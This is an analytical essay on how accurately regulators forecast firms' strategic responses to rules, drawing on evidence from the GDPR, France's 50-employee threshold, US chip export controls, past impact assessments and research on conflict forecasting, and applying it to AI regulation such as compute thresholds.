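CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper by the French privacy regulator, uses the app study to show how hard it is to separate a law's effects from the actions of big companies "acting on its behalf". CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has some interest in a more favorable verdict on the law, but the point is sound. If Google purged apps from its store partly because of the law, the purge was a strategic response and the missing apps were a second-order effect. An official who had asked app developers about their plans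 would not have learned of the purge, because the decision was Google's.

The evidence on entry is somewhat stronger, because the number of new apps halved on Apple's store too, which Google's policies can't easily explain. But something else that affected both stores might explain it, such as the market filling up. Entry began to fall before May 2018, which could mean either that developers saw the law coming or that the market had less room for new apps.

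A British study avoids some of these problems by comparing industries within one country. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reports the study's finding that 12% fewer firms entered and 13% more left industries that the British privacy regulator scrutinized more, relative to other industries. These effects are in the same direction as those in the app study but far smaller. A prediction in 2016 that the GDPR would reduce entry would probably have been right, but it is still unclear whether the reduction was closer to a tenth or a half.

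### Why lost entry is harder to foresee and to see

Apps that are never launched are harder to study than apps that leave the market, which have names, owners who can complain and users who may miss them. Researchers can only estimate how many more apps would have been launched without the rule. A regulator that consults an industry has the same problem, since it hears from existing companies, some of which would be glad to have fewer rivals.

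The apps that never appear may also be worth more than the ones that leave. The third of apps that left around the time of the GDPR had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. Their developers could compare each app's earnings with the cost of compliance, so they mostly gave up apps that hardly anyone used.

Someone with an idea for a new app has to guess. In Janßen and colleagues' model, a developer expects revenue of

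r = ρ + ε

where ρ is what the app would really earn and ε is the developer's error. The developer launches the app if r is greater than the cost of making it. A rule that raises the cost or lowers revenue makes developers drop the ideas with the lowest r. If their errors are small, they drop only apps that would have flopped. If the errors are large, they also drop some future hits without knowing it.

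Janßen and colleagues estimated the size of these errors by comparing the fall in launches with the fall in use. If developers can't predict at all which apps will succeed, halving the number of new apps should also halve their total use. New apps fell by 47.2%, and their use per Android phone user fell by 45.3%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%. So developers seem to have had only a slight idea which apps would succeed.

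From this, they calculated that the GDPR would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%. This is their least secure result, because it assumes that the law caused the whole fall in entry and that the missing apps were a random sample, and it leaves out any gain in privacy that users don't notice. App downloads also rose by about 16% between the last quarter of 2017 and the last quarter of 2018, according to the University of Oxford researchers, though a shortage of new apps might take longer to show.

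Entry and exit also respond at different times. The owner of an existing app can keep earning from it until the law takes effect. A developer planning a new app counts on several years of income, so a law two years away can already make the app a bad investment. A regulator that starts measuring on the day a rule takes effect may therefore count the spike in exit but miss part of the fall in entry.

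Official estimates also tend to miss firms that never enter the market. The European Commission's 2012 estimate for the GDPR concentrated on administrative costs, according to CNIL, and only existing firms have those. In AI, a startup that decides not to train a model doesn't make the news the way a leading developer does when it withdraws one from Europe.

### Investors and suppliers

Venture investment offers another way to look for lost entry, because investors help decide which new companies get started. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States. According to a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021), monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after enforcement began.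 The fall was about 31% for companies that depended more on data, 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for the earliest funding stages. These differences make the law a more likely cause, since a general European slump would be less likely to hit data companies hardest.

The size of the effect is less certain, because investment can move between the EU and the United States. Suppose each has 100 deals a month, and the GDPR leads investors to move ten from the EU to the United States. The EU then has 90 deals and the United States 110, so the EU appears to be 18% behind although it has lost only 10%. Johnson notes that the comparison could also understate the effect, if the GDPR reduced investment outside the EU as well. Any other shock that hit only the EU after May 2018 would also distort the comparison.

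A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated American from European investors. EU deals led by Americans fell by 20.63%, while deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, a decline that was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, perhaps because a local partner could better judge whether a company complied with the law. The GDPR seems to have changed who invested in European startups as well as how many deals took place.

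Rules can also affect competition between a company's suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside companies that websites use to show advertisements, play videos or count visitors. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be in France. One week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. They had mostly dropped smaller ones, so the market was 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook had gained share.

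By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, although a smaller effect remained among advertising suppliers. Websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators didn't fine this industry until the end of 2020. The recovery could also be ordinary growth, because websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade. Johnson and colleagues put more trust in the results from the first week, because three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline and few other things could have caused so sudden a change.

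Some economists had roughly predicted this. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker warned in 2015 that privacy rules could favour large companies because they would find it easier to get people's consent. Concentration did rise, but it did so whether or not websites asked visitors for consent. The websites themselves had chosen the big suppliers. A regulator that acted on the 2015 warning by making it easier for small companies to get consent would therefore have addressed the wrong cause.

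Surprisingly, websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a website with few European visitors risked a large fine for little business. The AI Act's fines also depend on worldwide revenue.

### The Porter hypothesis

The business scholar Michael Porter argued that a rule can prompt firms to make useful changes they would otherwise have missed. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) wrote that well-designed environmental standards can lead to "innovation offsets", improvements whose value makes up for some of the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that has to cut its waste may find a process that also uses less raw material.

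Many economists found this odd, because a firm should not need a law to make it save money by wasting less. Supporters reply that managers overlook savings they aren't looking for, or hesitate to pay for research that their rivals could copy. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney answered Porter and van der Linde with government estimates that controlling pollution cost the United States $102 billion in 1992, while the offsets came to less than $2 billion.

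Researchers now usually test three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that regulation leads to more innovation of some kind. The strong version is that this innovation makes firms more competitive. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it, produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental rules lead firms to innovate, has the most support. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed 84 of the most cited studies from 2016 to 2022 and found that researchers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the other two versions far more often. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers and found that environmental rules generally increase green innovation. This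 is a fairly modest claim, since a firm that must cut its emissions is likely to research ways to do so, and it may have moved its researchers from a more valuable project.

*The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* (2024) reports that Lanoie and colleagues tested the weak and strong versions together and found that regulation increased firms' research spending but had a negative net effect on their performance. Studies of the strong version have produced conflicting results. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 publications in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* because there was so little consensus, and the OECD also calls the evidence inconclusive. The OECD adds that policies that make it harder for new firms to enter could weaken competition and so lower productivity.

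The narrow version matters most for AI, because California's "trust but verify" approach relies on letting developers choose their own safety measures. The evidence for it is poor. Taxes and tradable permits are usually counted among the flexible environmental policies, because firms can decide how to respond to a price. But *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) describes two studies that linked stricter non-market rules to more green patents, while stricter market-based policies had no clear effect in one study and were associated with fewer patents in the other. A safety framework differs a lot from a pollution tax, so these findings are only a weak reason to doubt California's design, though they are a better reason not to expect a burst of safety research just because the law is flexible.

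The GDPR gives some support to the weak version outside environmental policy. Websites' use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled in 2018, according to Johnson and colleagues. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2022) uses a yearly survey to compare German firms that said data protection law had affected their innovation with firms that said it hadn't. The law had helped innovation according to 4.7% of firms and made it harder according to 35%, but both groups later innovated more than the firms that reported no effect.

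The firms that felt an effect may have been planning more innovation anyway. Blind and colleagues compared each group before and after the law, which removes lasting differences between the groups but not differences in their plans for 2018. They also found that the extra activity was mostly incremental, meaning small improvements to existing products, and that firms moved away from radical innovation. A regulator that only counted innovations would have missed this shift and considered the law a success.

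### French patents

In France, a different kind of rule had the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether the duties that firms take on at 50 employees reduce invention as well as growth. Larger firms are generally more likely to have patents, but the share of firms with patents dips just below 50 employees, and it rises more slowly with size above 50 than below. They call the dip an "innovation valley" in a shorter account of the research, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021).

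Firms that stop at 49 employees might be less ambitious anyway, so the dip alone doesn't show that the rule discourages invention. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their kind of product grew, which an individual firm can't control. Most firms innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, as one would expect if they didn't want to grow.

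They estimated the effect on the whole economy with a model in which firms grow by inventing better products and taking over markets from rivals. In this model, the French rule works like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduces innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. An earlier working paper by Aghion and colleagues (2021) put the reduction in innovation at 5.4%. About four fifths of the loss came from firms inventing less, and the rest from having fewer and smaller firms.

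The two figures are close, but both assume that firms pay the tax for as long as they stay above the threshold. Most of the estimated loss comes from larger firms. If the cost of crossing the threshold is mostly a one-off, as Gourio and Roys concluded from the sizes of French firms, a company with 500 employees has little left to pay and little reason to invent less. The estimate for the whole economy would then be much smaller, though the dip in innovation among firms just below 50 employees would remain.

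The rule discouraged incremental patents but not radical ones. Aghion and colleagues called a patent radical if it was among the most cited 10% in its field and year, and incremental otherwise. They got the same result when they measured a patent's novelty from its text instead of its citations.

To see why, suppose that crossing the threshold costs a firm with 49 employees about €14,000 a year, close to the estimate by Garicano and colleagues. A small improvement that would bring in €8,000 a year but require three more workers isn't worth making. An invention that would bring in €300,000 is worth making with or without the rule. Aghion and colleagues write that a firm that decides to innovate has a reason to "swing for the fence". The inventions also tended to save labour, which lets a firm produce more without hiring a fiftieth worker.

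The French threshold thus discouraged small innovations, while the GDPR seems to have discouraged big ones. These findings are compatible because the rules work differently. The French rule penalizes small amounts of growth proportionally more than large amounts. The GDPR makes new uses of personal data legally uncertain, and radical products are more likely to involve such uses. However, even similar rules can have different effects. Aghion and colleagues cite a cross-country study of employment protection that found stricter laws reduced radical innovation without affecting incremental innovation.

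An AI regulator would therefore have to look at how its own rule works before borrowing a forecast from another industry. A compute threshold resembles the French rule. A developer whose best model is just below 10²⁶ FLOP has little reason to train one slightly above it, but a much larger model may still be worth the cost. The threshold could lead some developers to make one large jump instead of several small ones, leaving regulators fewer intermediate models to learn from. No developer is known to have done this, and competition may push developers to release every improvement they can.

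### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

American controls on exports of advanced chips to China are the clearest case of a rule redirecting AI research. They are a security measure rather than a safety rule, and they aim to hold back Chinese AI, particularly for military use, so any method of doing more with fewer chips undermines them. A safety rule conflicts with efficiency in this way only if it uses compute as its threshold. Still, the chip controls show how a few rich, fast-moving technology companies respond to numerical limits.

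In October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued export controls on chips that reached both of two limits, one for computing speed and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, reached both. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a version of its next chip, the H100, with slower data exchange as the H800.

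The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023, eleven months after Nvidia announced the A800. It replaced the limit on data exchange with one on computing speed relative to chip area, so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by combining many small chips. The new rule scored a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

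The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it read memory faster, and the rule didn't restrict memory speed. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions. Reasoning models such as o1 use more compute at that stage, so they made the H20 more useful than it would have seemed when officials drafted the rule.

Officials had expected another redesign. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get just under the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, sixteen months later and under a new president. That summer it agreed to let sales resume. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200's processing performance is more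 than three times the 2022 limit.

Raimondo correctly predicted the response and roughly when it would come, but her prediction didn't make the correction any faster. The later reversals happened because the government changed its mind about what it wanted to sell, and had little to do with loopholes. A forecast of how Nvidia would respond to the 2023 rule could not have included that change.

### Research on training with less compute

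Chinese developers also changed how they trained their models. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to communicate with the others, and arranged the work so the chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less computing power than the usual 16-bit ones.

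The 8-bit arithmetic is weak evidence that the controls changed DeepSeek's research, because any developer would want cheaper training. The work on communication between chips is better evidence, because Nvidia had slowed that communication to comply with the 2022 rule. Engineers with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to spend months on this work. The rule's effect also outlasted its limit on data exchange, which the Commerce Department had abandoned a year before DeepSeek published its methods.

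The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Dean Ball's 2024 post against compute thresholds applied the same reasoning to Chinese companies cut off from American chips. An official could not have used either argument to predict how much compute the new methods would save, or which company would find them.

In May 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Huawei and other Chinese companies have since put a lot of effort into AI chips, but the Chinese government had made domestic chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the US export controls, so it is hard to say how much of this work the controls caused.

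## How accurate official forecasts of regulation have been

Governments already publish forecasts of what new rules will do, called regulatory impact assessments, in which officials estimate a proposed rule's costs and benefits and compare it with alternatives. American agencies have had to write them for major rules since the Reagan administration, and the European Commission writes them for its main proposals. Researchers can check the accuracy of these ex ante assessments, made before a rule applies, by comparing them with ex post assessments, which measure its effects afterwards.

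### What the assessments count

Officials usually forecast the cost of a regulation by multiplying the number of plants it covers by the cost per plant. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of an industry of 100 plants that each spend $200,000 to cut pollution, for a total of $20 million. Officials normally take the number of plants from the industry as it stands, and the cost per plant from equipment already on sale. They in effect assume that companies will comply by buying that equipment and will keep their present size, location and products.

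Forecasts can be badly wrong when they assume that people won't adapt to a rule. When American officials set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, they relied on an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers found ways to protect their herds and destroyed only three animals.

Harrington and colleagues also note that American assessments left out investment that a rule discourages, innovation that it delays, and customers who switch to other products. Agencies routinely counted equipment and running costs, and sometimes plant closures, but they mostly had no credible data on the omitted effects, which are also hard to trace to any single rule.

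These omissions can make a rule that companies avoided appear to have cost less than expected. Suppose officials forecast that a rule will cost 100 companies $1 million each, but 20 of them split into smaller firms that it doesn't cover. The total cost is then $80 million instead of $100 million. Researchers who later add up the compliance costs will conclude that officials overestimated them, even though a fifth of the companies escaped the rule.

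### Twenty-five rules compared with their forecasts

Harrington and Morgenstern, in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, distinguish judging an assessment by the quality of its analysis from judging it by the accuracy of its predictions. Few people have tried to judge the predictions, and agencies have little reason to check their own because the results may embarrass them.

Harrington and colleagues searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with both a cost forecast from a competent agency and a detailed estimate made afterwards, usually by an independent researcher. They found 25, of which 18 were American federal rules, four came from California and three from other countries. Most concerned pollution or safety at work. Harrington and colleagues called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within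 25% of the forecast.

| Forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract reports six underestimates of total cost, but its case-by-case results show two for total cost and six for unit cost. In a later journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) covered 28 rules and found that total cost was overestimated for 14 and underestimated for three.

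Unexpected innovation was an important reason for the overestimates. In 1986, for example, when analysts estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could produce the coolant HFC-134a commercially. From 1991, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Analysts also assumed that scrubbers, which clean the smoke from power plants, would remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95%.

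Agencies also misjudged how much firms would do to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them, but they tended to overestimate how much their rules would reduce harm. Companies spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. In four of the 12 cases where the agency overestimated total cost, compliance differed substantially from what it had expected, so the lower cost came with smaller benefits to the public.

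Harrington and colleagues give three further reasons why agencies overestimate costs. Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without updating the estimate. They sometimes deliberately estimate the maximum cost to protect the rule in court. Companies complain loudly when estimates are too low, while nobody has much reason to complain when they are too high.

Forecasts were worst for rules that left firms the most freedom. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits or road tolls, and agencies overestimated costs for at least seven of them. Economists like to study such rules, so the sample may overrepresent them. Still, a plausible explanation for the errors is that the more ways a firm has to comply, the harder it is to guess which one it will choose. California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, which should make its costs harder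 to forecast than those of a detailed standard.

### Whether the forecasts were biased

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys comparing forecast and actual costs. In all ten, more forecasts were too high than too low, though sometimes by a small margin. The White House budget office, for instance, counted 16 too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. In most of the surveys, the average ratio of forecast to actual cost was also above one. But Simpson, an EPA economist, argues that neither finding proves that forecasts are biased, meaning wrong on average.

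Suppose officials forecast that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Eight turn out to cost $60 million and two cost $260 million. The total is $1 billion, exactly as forecast, so the forecasts were right on average. Yet eight of the ten were too high, and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is

(8 × 100/60 + 2 × 100/260) ÷ 10 ≈ 1.41

Two very expensive rules skew the costs in this example, pulling the average well above the typical cost. The ratio can mislead even when costs aren't skewed. In Simpson's own example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the best forecast is 100. The ratio will be either 2 or ⅔, for an average of 1⅓.

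Simpson gives several reasons to expect skewed costs. One is that total cost comes from multiplying uncertain numbers, such as the cost per plant and the number of plants, so the total is very high if both happen to be high.

A fairer test is to check whether later costs rise one for one with forecasts. Simpson found only 18 rules with usable figures, seven of them from Harrington and colleagues, and fitted this line:

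later cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast cost

Unbiased forecasts should give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and chance could explain the small difference between those values and the estimates here. But with so few rules, the test could easily miss a moderate bias, since the 95% range for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13.

Skew probably doesn't explain all of Harrington and colleagues' findings. If it did, we would expect a few rules to cost far more than forecast, like the two expensive ones in the example. But agencies underestimated the total cost of only two rules, both fairly small, and overestimates were more common among the large ones. More recently, Morgenstern (2018) made 34 comparisons in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. I think a modest upward bias is likely, at least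 for environmental rules.

The size of individual errors matters more than their average when predicting strategic responses. In Simpson's sample, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. The range of revenues over which firms gain by staying below a threshold widens in proportion to the compliance cost, so officials who forecast 11 times the actual cost will expect avoidance across a range 11 times too wide.

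### The forecast for the GDPR

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) for the GDPR predicted that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, mostly by replacing 27 different national laws. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) attributed unnecessary costs to those laws.

To estimate those costs, the Commission started with 8.8 million organisations that handled personal data. Surveys had found that 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries. The Commission applied this share to all 8.8 million and assumed that half of the result had some legal presence abroad, which left about 926,000. It estimated that each would spend €5,000 every five years on adapting to each extra country's law: €2,500 for legal work, €2,000 for translation and €500 for clerical work. The Commission counted most of these organisations as active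 in four extra countries and arrived at €2.9 billion a year.

The estimate of net savings was fragile. Reviewers inside the European Commission (2012) had asked for more evidence that fragmented laws were a problem, and the Commission then revised all its calculations of paperwork costs. Even so, the final version is inconsistent, with a net saving of €2.3 billion in the main text and €1.56 billion in an annex. According to the law firm Hunton, Britain's Ministry of Justice disagreed that there would be a net saving, announcing in November 2012 that the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

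Later research hasn't settled the dispute. CNIL says the GDPR's effect on the whole economy can't yet be measured convincingly. It cites a 2024 study by Frey and Presidente that found the law reduced the profits of EU technology firms by 2.1% but did not reduce their sales. This finding covers the cost to only one industry, so it can't confirm or refute a forecast about paperwork across the whole economy.

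The Commission also predicted some strategic responses but did not quantify them. It expected common rules to lower barriers to entry and to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient country. It warned that stricter rules might discourage some foreign companies from doing business in the EU.

The Commission's prediction about market entry was probably wrong in direction, since fewer new apps later appeared and fewer new firms entered the British industries that the privacy regulator watched most closely. The Commission had based the prediction on the paperwork that companies with offices in several countries would save. A startup in one country had little such paperwork to save but still had to meet most of the new duties. The Commission was more accurate about innovation, where it expected the law to create business for makers of privacy technology. CNIL confirms that such an industry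 has developed.

### The forecast for the AI Act

The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's assessments before publication, reproduced figures from a draft. The draft estimated that a company would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to make one high-risk AI system comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost at €100 million to €500 million.

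These figures depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk, which the Commission assumed to be 10%. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned this share in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* and asked the Parliament's own assessment unit to redo the work.

The estimate also left out what could be a new company's largest expense, the quality management system that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have. This is a set of internal procedures for keeping products up to standard. CEPS (2021), whose researchers worked on the study behind the assessment, put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The figure of up to €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cite appears to be the top of that range plus a year's maintenance.

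Commission staff defended leaving quality management systems out of the cost estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they said that most companies making AI already had such a system, so including it would be "misleading". That may be fair for established companies. But a startup may have to build the system from scratch, so the estimate was least accurate for the firms most likely to stay out of the market. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a critic of the Act, made a similar omission. Its own, higher estimate included quality management but not the investment that the Act might deter.

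The Regulatory Scrutiny Board did ask about strategic responses. When it rejected the Commission's first draft after a meeting in December 2020, it told the Commission to assess, among other things, whether companies would develop some high-risk AI outside Europe and whether the costs would keep small firms out of some markets. In March 2021 it approved a revised draft, but still found the costs too uncertain to tell whether they would shut out small firms and newcomers. Its second opinion doesn't mention development abroad.

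Nobody can test the cost forecast yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that objects to the amendment, says the Commission didn't provide a "robust impact assessment" for it.

There seems to have been no official forecast for general-purpose models. Legislators added the duties for these models after the Commission had finished its assessment, and were still negotiating the definition of a general-purpose model in December 2023. Voss's request concerned high-risk systems and came too early to cover these duties. So the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP apparently became law without a published official estimate of what compliance would cost developers or how they might reorganize to avoid it. Researchers have since forecast how many models will cross the threshold, which is a different question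 from how many developers will try to stay below it.

### The few forecasts of behaviour

Past impact assessments are a reasonable test of how well officials forecast costs, but they can hardly test forecasts of restructuring, because officials rarely made any. Newer research hasn't filled this gap. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 significant EPA rules and found that most dealt with how firms had complied. Evidence on compliance is closer to evidence of a strategic response than a cost figure is, but it leaves out firms that shrank, moved or never started.

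A few of Harrington and colleagues' cases include a forecast of how people would respond. When Singapore began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 1975, officials expected morning traffic there to fall by 25% to 30%. It fell by a third to a half, and congestion got worse in other parts of the city. In Bergen, Norway, officials expected a toll to reduce traffic by 3%, and it fell by 6% to 7% in the first year. In both cities, officials correctly predicted that traffic would fall but underestimated how much.

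The EPA correctly predicted how farmers would respond to a ban on the pesticide aldicarb, but the substitutes they used worked far less well than the agency had expected. OSHA expected companies to redesign their plants to meet its 1978 limits on workers' exposure to lead, but they mostly gave workers protective gear, and lead levels in the air stayed very high for years. Early evidence suggested that the EPA's 1993 rule on coke ovens had added to a rise in imported coke, so some production may have moved abroad.

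The traffic forecasts were probably easier to make than forecasts about AI developers. Thousands of drivers faced the same charge and had only a few ways to avoid it, so one driver's unusual choice barely affected the total. Few companies develop frontier AI, so one company's decision could make the whole forecast wrong.

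## Which forecasting methods predict strategic choices best

Impact assessments mostly forecast what compliance will cost, so their record is a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast a company's choices. Researchers have tested forecasts of choices more directly by asking people to predict decisions in real disputes without telling them the outcomes. Much of this work comes from forecasting researcher Kesten Green.

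### Acting out a dispute

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested forecasting methods on eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for an American telephone company and a disagreement between Iraq and Syria over water from the Euphrates. Forecasters read a short description, usually with the names changed, and chose among three to six possible outcomes. A forecast counted as right if it matched what the parties had done. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gave the same eight conflicts to experts on conflict.

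| Method | Forecasters | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | None | None | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 354 | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | Conflict experts | 106 | 32% |
| Game theorists' judgement | Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Structured analogies | Conflict experts | 97 | 46% |
| Simulated interaction | Students | 105 | 62% |

In a simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and the outcome they reach is the forecast. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this on the nurses' dispute. The nurses were angry because management had offered them a much smaller raise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green divided 110 people, nearly all students, into 22 groups, each with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read role descriptions and stayed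 in character. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. The players then ticked the outcome on a list that matched their agreement, and in 18 of the 22 groups this was the outcome of the real dispute.

The nurses' dispute was fairly easy to forecast, since 64% of the students using unaided judgement also got it right. Simulation made more difference when an appliance maker proposed an unusual plan for selling its goods through a supermarket chain. In that case, 75% of simulations matched the actual decision, compared with 15% of students' unaided forecasts.

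Taking the most common result of several simulations gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts. To see why this helps, suppose each simulation has a 60% chance of reaching the real outcome and a 20% chance of reaching each of two other outcomes. The real outcome will then be the single most common result in about 86% of batches of ten. Combining helps much less when individual forecasts are barely better than chance, as with the game theorists, whose most common choice was right in only three conflicts.

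For officials who can't run a simulation, imagining themselves in a company's position doesn't seem to be a good substitute. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked naval postgraduates and second-year students to imagine themselves in the positions of the parties to nine conflicts. The postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% by chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. One person apparently can't work out how several parties will react to each other's moves.

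Experts' confidence isn't a reliable guide to their accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt very confident about and 41% of those they felt less confident about.

### How far the results carry over to regulation

None of the eight conflicts was about how companies would respond to a new law. For most of them, the researchers listed the possible outcomes after the conflict had ended, so they could make sure the list included the actual one. A regulator has to write the list in advance and may leave out what a company will do.

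The evidence also comes mostly from two people, Green and J. Scott Armstrong. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) defended Green's first study and argued that its design had favoured the game theorists, who volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names. But Armstrong was hardly independent, since he had supplied four of the six conflicts and much of the data. He acknowledged that more conflicts would make the results more convincing and called for a replication by someone who believed in game theory. Green's 2005 study added three conflicts of types that game theorists had written about, and simulations were right 63% of the time, close to the earlier rate. *Wisdom of group forecasts*, a later experiment by other researchers, examined a different question, how playing a role changes the way groups adjust a forecast.

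Green's study tested the judgment of game theorists more than game theory itself, since the theorists spent about 40 minutes on each conflict and there is no sign that they built formal models.

In one conflict that Armstrong, and later Green, excluded from the averages, game theorists were right 84% of the time, role-players 76% and unaided forecasters 34%. The board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products, and the customers had no part in the discussion. The economist Herbert Gintis has suggested that people act like self-interested calculators in impersonal markets but behave quite differently when they deal with each other directly.

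This excluded case may be the most relevant one for AI regulators. A developer deciding whether to keep a model under a compute threshold is in much the same position as the drug company's board, so economic reasoning, including game-theoretic models of AI safety rules, may predict its choice fairly well. Simulated interaction suits decisions that depend on bargaining, such as when a developer threatens to leave a market in the hope that the government will soften the rule. A single case is weak support for dividing the methods this way, but the eight conflicts that involved interaction are consistent with it.

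### Comparing a new case with old ones

Experts did better than chance when they compared each conflict systematically with earlier ones. In Green and Armstrong's method, called structured analogies, an administrator describes the conflict and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists similar past cases, rates their similarity from 0 to 10 and matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. The administrator then takes the outcome matched to the case the expert rated most similar as that expert's forecast. Green and Armstrong used a rule for this last step because they thought experts knew useful cases but were unreliable at weighing them.

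Comparing a project with similar past ones can give a more accurate forecast than the team's own estimate, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found when his team was designing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they made that estimate, Kahneman asked an experienced member to recall similar projects. The member said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years.

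A regulator that looks at only one past case can easily pick a misleading one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on the example of Milford Haven, a British port that hadn't been operating long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

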